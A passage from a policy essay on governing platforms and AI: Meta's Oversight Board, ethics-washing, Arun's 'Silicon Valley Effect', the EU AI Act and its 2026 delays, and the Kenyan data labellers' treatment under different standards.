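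Arun concludes from this that the Board must show it will limit Facebook's freedom to accommodate political leaders where there is a real risk of harm, and that Facebook should weigh the fear of retaliation by some governments against the long-term respect of powerful states and publics. The advice to Facebook rests on an optimistic guess about what powerful states want. In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, which suggests that a powerful state can also push the company towards weaker moderation. Protection that depends on an ally is fragile in any case, because the ally may lose interest.

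### Law written for states in the hands of companies

Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* uses the UN Guiding Principles to answer the "legal impossibility" argument that companies cannot apply treaties written for states. People in the debate disagree about what following the treaties would involve and whether it would do much good, but few think companies are forbidden to follow them.

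Susan Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, supports using human rights law as a standard for social media companies, provided that someone first works out whether and how each provision applies to them. She notes that these companies regulate more speech than any government does, largely in secret, and that human rights law is the best-known set of rules for governing speech.

Sander does much of the work of adapting Article 19 to platforms. Legality is the easiest part to adapt. A platform can't pass laws, but it can publish precise rules in its users' languages, give examples, announce changes and keep an archive of old versions. Legitimate aims have to be read more broadly. Sander would let a platform rely on "the rights of others" to protect children, and even to run a site for dog photographs that excludes other pets, since the owner has rights to property and expression.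 This is sensible for a dog site, but for a company of Facebook's size it weakens the closed list of legitimate aims, because nearly any business choice could count as an exercise of somebody's rights. Restraining platforms then depends mostly on the necessity test, which Sander considers the hardest part to apply because existing case law concerns states and is sometimes inconsistent.

Facebook said that it looked to Article 19 for guidance and that the core question was whether a restriction was necessary to prevent harm. *Applying International Human Rights Law for Use by Facebook* objects that this reduces all three parts of the test to an undefined "risk of harm", which leaves the company deciding case by case as before. With the Kashmir policy, for example, Facebook could describe a possible block as a harm and end its analysis there, whereas the full test would also require a public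 rule and a permitted aim.

Helfer and Land are more hopeful about the Board than most of its critics. They think people judge it harshly because they compare it with a national court, when it is more like an international human rights tribunal. Those tribunals also depend on the consent of the body they judge, hear a tiny share of possible cases and struggle to enforce their rulings. They have still had influence, by pressing governments to change their procedures and by building up interpretations that others cite. Helfer and Land want the Board to do the same, and report that it already bases decisions on human rights law and asks Meta about its algorithms and contacts with governments. They also warn that Meta could use the Board to fend off stricter regulation.

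The comparison between the Board and a regional human rights court has a weakness. A state under such a court has accepted a treaty with other states, and leaving it would harm its diplomatic relations. Meta wrote the Board's rules, and the Board probably can't survive without Meta's money. Arun's description of the Board as a self-regulatory body is more accurate on this point, although Helfer and Land are right that the Board's reasoning can be useful outside the company.

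Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, has doubts about both the law and the Board. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), she asks why companies known for pursuing growth were so quick to say they would follow human rights law. One likely reason is that a flexible, non-binding standard places few constraints on them. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), she credits the Board with real independence and with getting Meta to make reforms, but she objects to treating legitimacy as the measure of success. A body can win respect for its careful opinions while the systems that handle billions of posts change little. This is a problem for Arun's 2022 essay on what the Board must do to look independent and legitimate.

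Brenda Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, adds that human rights-based moderation gives power to experts while appearing to give it to the people. Arun's weak publics could lose out under this arrangement too, because a Kashmiri activist is no better placed to argue about proportionality before a panel of specialists than before a court.

### The Board in 2026 and the AI companies

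The Oversight Board still has the same basic powers. In a 2025 case, *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, it overturned Meta's removal of a political poem that a user had posted across several images on Instagram. Moderators had looked at only one image, which contained slurs. The Board recommended that moderators see the whole post before deciding, but Meta can reject that advice.

Meta also continues to restrict posts under local law. Its *Content Restrictions Case studies* lists an August 2026 request from Saudi Arabia to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, whose content included political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. In a Vietnamese case, Meta found no breach of its own rules but temporarily restricted 23 pages and profiles, told the users, and took no action on another 77. Such disclosure makes government requests easier to see, but not internal lists like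 the one on Kashmir, because there the company acts without a request.

No leading AI company appears to have an outside body that hears users' complaints and can overrule the company. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors, and OpenAI has a safety committee, but neither was designed to hear users' appeals. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, but that power does not obviously extend to the answers of Meta's chatbot. If a chatbot declined to discuss Kashmiri independence with a user in India, the user would probably have no independent panel to appeal to, and there would be no deleted post for a panel to restore.

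## Voluntary principles, company influence and risk-based regulation

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published principles for AI in 2018, six years before the EU passed its AI Act. Critics call it ethics-washing when a company adopts such voluntary principles to look responsible or to delay binding law.

### Ethics as a substitute for law

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. In one of his examples, quoted in DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing on a 2018 conference panel how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had been caught up in a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for it.

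In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, a chapter for the same handbook as Arun's, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) call AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone, including companies, can fill with the content they prefer. They found almost no discussion of enforcement in the industry's codes. Few codes mentioned that principles might conflict, and those that did offered little advice beyond asking an ethics expert. Yeung and her co-authors would use human rights standards instead, though they claim only that these address many of the concerns people raise about AI.

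In *Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'* (2021), Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Elizabeth Gibbons reviewed 15 sets of guidelines picked as the strongest on human rights. Only about half were grounded in human rights law. The others tended to mention human rights without any enforceable standard and to focus on privacy. A random sample would probably have been weaker on human rights.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use the word "ethics" to support deregulation, but she thinks some critics now dismiss moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise, which she calls "ethics bashing". This is a fair warning for supporters of human rights law too. Anyone who objects to paying people $2 an hour to read violent and abusive text all day is making a moral argument, and it would be a good one even if no treaty covered the work.

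Arun's 2024 essay criticizes self-regulation and a policy debate led by companies, though it does not use the term "ethics-washing". Her view is closest to the criticism, made in a paper abstract on The Living Library, that tech ethics concentrates on individual engineers and product design and neglects the structures of the companies that employ them. Critics of ethics-washing accuse companies of avoiding law, whereas Arun worries more that companies will get the law they want. Yeung and her co-authors noted that by 2019 Microsoft was already asking governments to regulate facial recognition.

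### From competition to lawmaking

Arun begins her 2024 essay by recalling how Facebook's public policy team grew in Delhi. When she first met the company's head of public policy in India, the woman had one assistant and a desk in a shared workspace. Within five years, her team was large enough to have its own office in the centre of the city. Arun calls the wider pattern "corporate imperialism", meaning that large technology companies expand across borders in search of labour, data and markets, and gain power over people and governments as they do.

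Arun argues that a company that pays more for labour than its rivals will lose ground, so companies look for places where the law lets them pay less or take more risks. She cites Julian Posada's study of labelling platforms in Latin America, which concluded that American companies, often through intermediaries, use poorly paid workers in countries in crisis. These workers see one another as competitors, so they don't bargain together. Companies also experiment on people in such places. Microsoft piloted its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in India, and apparently ignored Indian users' reports of disturbing conversations until a *New York Times* journalist described his own.

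Companies also try to shape the law itself. In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a book review for the American site Lawfare, Arun (2025) describes them lobbying the World Trade Organization, lawmakers and courts around the world. One of her examples is California's Proposition 22, which lets Uber and Lyft avoid employment law by classifying their drivers as independent contractors. She also points out that ordinary contract and trade secrets law already gives companies exclusive control over the data they collect. Companies don't always need new laws, because existing laws or the absence of a law may already serve their interests.

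Arun (2025) calls companies' influence over AI rules the "Silicon Valley Effect," which is also the title of her article in the *Stanford Journal of International Law*. She drafted the article in 2023 and 2024, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025). She argues that leading AI companies shape the transnational legal order for AI, the formal and informal rules that apply across several countries, and steer debate among regulators away from how the companies' practices harm people. The resulting rules, including domestic regulation and treaties, protect the companies from stricter ones.

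Arun argues that a country that acts alone mostly moves the harm elsewhere. She compares AI with pesticides that the United States has banned but manufacturers still export. Farmers abroad spray them on crops, and American shops sell some of those crops. Countries eventually acted together against the insecticide DDT, and Arun wants powerful states to identify and restrict "the algorithmic equivalent of DDT" from the start.

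The pesticide comparison works better for some harms than for others. Arun imagines a security system trained on old terrorist lists that still flags people connected with Nelson Mandela, whom governments once listed as a terrorist. Such a system could easily be sold back into the countries that compiled the lists. But low pay in Nairobi doesn't affect American consumers the way pesticide residue does. Arun adds that persecution abroad eventually sends asylum seekers to richer countries, which is true, but that connection is much looser. Her case on labour rests mainly on what companies owe the workers and less on users' self-interest.

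Arun proposes that states "stop relying solely on domestic regulation" and develop harmonised rules in the public interest. She thinks scholars have missed this need because those who study the technology industry tend to favour local regulation, while those who study global law tend to focus on states.

### The Brussels Effect

Arun's phrase echoes the "Brussels Effect", a term from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. As summarised in *The Beijing Effect*, it describes how companies' global operations move towards EU rules. Companies do this because the EU market is too big to leave and running one version of a product can be cheaper than running two. Governments may then copy the rules. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that several governments modelled their laws on the EU's data privacy framework.

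Bradford therefore expects strict rules in one place to improve conduct elsewhere, while Arun expects companies to move their bad conduct to other places. Both can be right, depending on how much it costs a company to keep two standards. Retraining a large model for each country is expensive, so a European rule about the model itself may well spread. Arun's account fits better for labelling work, which is easy to move, and for facial recognition, which a company can sell to one government at a time.

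Bradford's *Digital Empires* treats the United States, China and the EU as rival regulatory powers. Arun has described Silicon Valley as operating "like a fourth digital empire". This treats the companies as a power separate from Washington, a distinction that has been harder to maintain since 2025. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) argued that the Trump administration was putting both American and foreign regulators under a government that Big Tech increasingly dominated. If so, the companies' influence abroad runs largely through the US government, and a theory focused on states would also cover it. Arun could answer that the companies first had to win over that government.

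It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act will have a Brussels Effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, written soon after the Act passed, said it was too early to measure one. The EU has since postponed many of the rules that companies would need to apply outside the EU for such an effect to occur.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The Act is the leading example of risk-based regulation, which scales legal duties to the estimated risk of a system or use. European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels:

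- **Unacceptable risk.** The EU bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- **High risk.** Developers and users of systems that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan have to meet detailed requirements, such as risk management and human oversight.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine.
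- **Minimal risk.** Most systems, such as spam filters, face no new duties.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

Article 27 comes closest to what Arun proposed in 2019. It requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, these organisations are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain purposes in credit and insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it might do to those people, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator.

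A welfare ministry in Europe that wanted a system like the one in Salta would probably have to do all this. But the article does not require the ministry to consult the girls concerned, and it places the duty on the organisation using the system, not on the company that designed it. Arun wanted both consultation and assessment at the design stage.

Nobody has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. Most of the Act's general provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, and the first eight bans since February 2025. But in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties, including Article 27. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Public authorities have until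 August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design before then.

Arun could reasonably see the delay as an example of the Silicon Valley Effect. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. On 10 November that year, nine days before the Commission proposed the omnibus, Arun posted that she had predicted the effect "would eventually overpower even strong jurisdictions". She did not say which event she had in mind.

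But lobbying budgets measure companies' effort and don't show what it achieved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives another explanation, which is that technical standards and national supervisors arrived late. These delays were a real problem. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

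The omnibus postponed rules without repealing them, and it also added measures that companies probably didn't want. It introduced a ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also gave the EU's AI Office power to inspect the premises of some AI companies and to fine them daily until they comply. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time.

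Companies may have more influence over how regulators apply the Act. Developers of general-purpose models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports a warning that public authorities may come to depend on the infrastructure and expertise of the companies they oversee. This is closer to the process Arun describes, although the AI Office still enforces the law and companies can decline to sign the code.

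Arun does not reject risk-based regulation, but in her 2024 essay she calls the current debate's view of risk, and of who is at risk, "myopic", and asks regulators to include harm to workers and people abroad. The Act largely leaves them out. Its bans cover the European market. In a case very close to Arun's pesticide example, a European company could still sell an emotion recognition system to an employer outside the EU, provided that nobody used the results in the EU.

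### Kenyan data labellers under three standards

OpenAI's Kenyan labellers, who were paid less than $2 an hour, show how the choice of standard matters in practice, though Arun does not make this comparison. They had little time to judge each disturbing text and said the counselling was inadequate, which the company disputed. Their experience was not unusual. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* cites a 2025 survey of 76 data workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya that recorded 60 severe incidents of psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Some workers had contracts as short as five days.

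An ethics principle would require very little of OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to use advanced AI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity. These promises cover how people use AI but not how the company makes it. OpenAI could say that the labelling served the charter because it made ChatGPT less abusive. A code with a clause on fair treatment of workers would protect labellers better, but OpenAI would decide what "fair" meant and a labeller could not enforce the clause.

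The EU AI Act treats labelling only as a matter of data quality. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage how they label training data to keep errors and bias out of the system. A well-run project with accurate labels could satisfy this rule while paying labellers $1.50 an hour. The Act treats AI that manages workers as high-risk, but it would not normally apply to software that assigns tasks in Nairobi. Article 27 would not help these workers either, because it concerns people affected by the use of a system, not those who helped build it.

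Human rights due diligence covers the labellers directly. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should look for harm done by its suppliers as well as its own. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which Kenya has joined, recognises rights to fair wages, safe working conditions and health. Before signing with Sama, OpenAI should have found out what the workers would be paid and what they would have to read, and asked them or their representatives about the risks. It could then have written minimum pay, time limits, counselling and a complaints procedure into the contract. *Time* magazine, which broke the story in 2023, reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, so higher wages were probably possible. OpenAI should also have considered what would happen to the workers when the contract ended.

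Due diligence demands the most of companies here, but it is voluntary under the Guiding Principles. People can also disagree about how much counts as "fair wages". A separate EU directive will make due diligence compulsory for some companies, including for harm in their supply chains abroad. In early 2026, the EU limited the directive to very large companies and postponed it to 2029.

Kenyan labour law offers another way to protect the workers, and Kenyan courts have allowed content moderators to bring claims against Meta. Some of those moderators lost their jobs and their right to live in Kenya in the process.

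### The case for risk-based law

The labelling case favours human rights standards because it concerns people the AI Act was not written to protect. For people inside the EU, risk-based law has important advantages. Its duties bind companies, and a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while no UN body can impose a similar penalty.

Risk-based law is also easier to follow. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can see from the Act's list that its product is high-risk. Lane's review found few human rights documents that gave AI businesses specific duties of this kind. Since most AI does little harm, sorting systems by risk also lets a small regulator concentrate on those that could do serious harm.

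A precise list protects only against harms that its drafters thought of. Risk regulation can also accept some harm if the overall risk is low enough. If a welfare system wrongly cuts off one claimant in ten thousand, a regulator might reasonably approve it. That claimant still has a right to social security and to a remedy, and human rights law lets her complain however low the overall error rate is. Europeans can often use both kinds of law, since the AI Act leaves their other rights in place. The choice between them is harder for people in countries that have neither a working AI law nor a court that will enforce rights.

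The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, has tried to combine the two approaches. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty that countries outside Europe may join. States must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies. They must also ensure that AI's effects on all three are assessed, with more demanding measures for more severe or more likely harms.

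The convention is weaker on companies. States must apply it to public bodies and to private companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may instead deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". Euractiv reported during the negotiations that the United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, was leading a push to exempt private companies unless a state chose to include them. The final text is a compromise. It gives no international court the power to hear a labeller's complaint.

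### Can treaties restrain the companies that shape them?

Arun's 2019 chapter presents human rights law as a threshold for judging companies and governments, but her 2025 article lists treaties among the rules through which industry protects itself. If companies can bend treaties to suit their business, it is less clear why a human rights treaty would restrain them.

Companies can influence some treaties more than others. In her 2024 essay, Arun cites Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that the United States and China use trade negotiations to make sure that developing countries keep permitting data collection. AI companies have an interest in trade agreements that stop governments from restricting data flows. The two human rights covenants are older than the AI industry and very hard to amend, so no AI company had a chance to weaken the right to health.

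This protects the covenants' text better than it protects their interpretation. UN experts and governments still have to decide what the covenants require of AI, and companies can take part in those discussions. Arun points out that Microsoft has an office at the UN. The Guiding Principles are even more open to company influence, because they leave a company to carry out its own due diligence. A company might accept that people have a right to privacy but could argue for years about whether a short internal checklist is enough to respect it.

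The harmonised rules that Arun now recommends would be more vulnerable to company influence than the old covenants, since governments would have to negotiate them while the companies are at their most powerful. A treaty with weak common standards might also stop a stricter country from going further, and companies could cite it as proof that the matter was settled. Arun writes in her abstract that the rules should be "in the public interest", but she does not explain there how negotiators would keep them that way. At the least, they could disclose their meetings with companies, include labour and civil society groups in the negotiations, and let any country exceed the treaty's standards.

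Existing courts may be able to hold companies accountable in some cases without a new treaty. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that people could sue Meta in Kenya over its alleged part in spreading posts that led to ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Arun welcomed the ruling as "a transnational approach for a transnational company". The claimants still had to prove that Meta was responsible.
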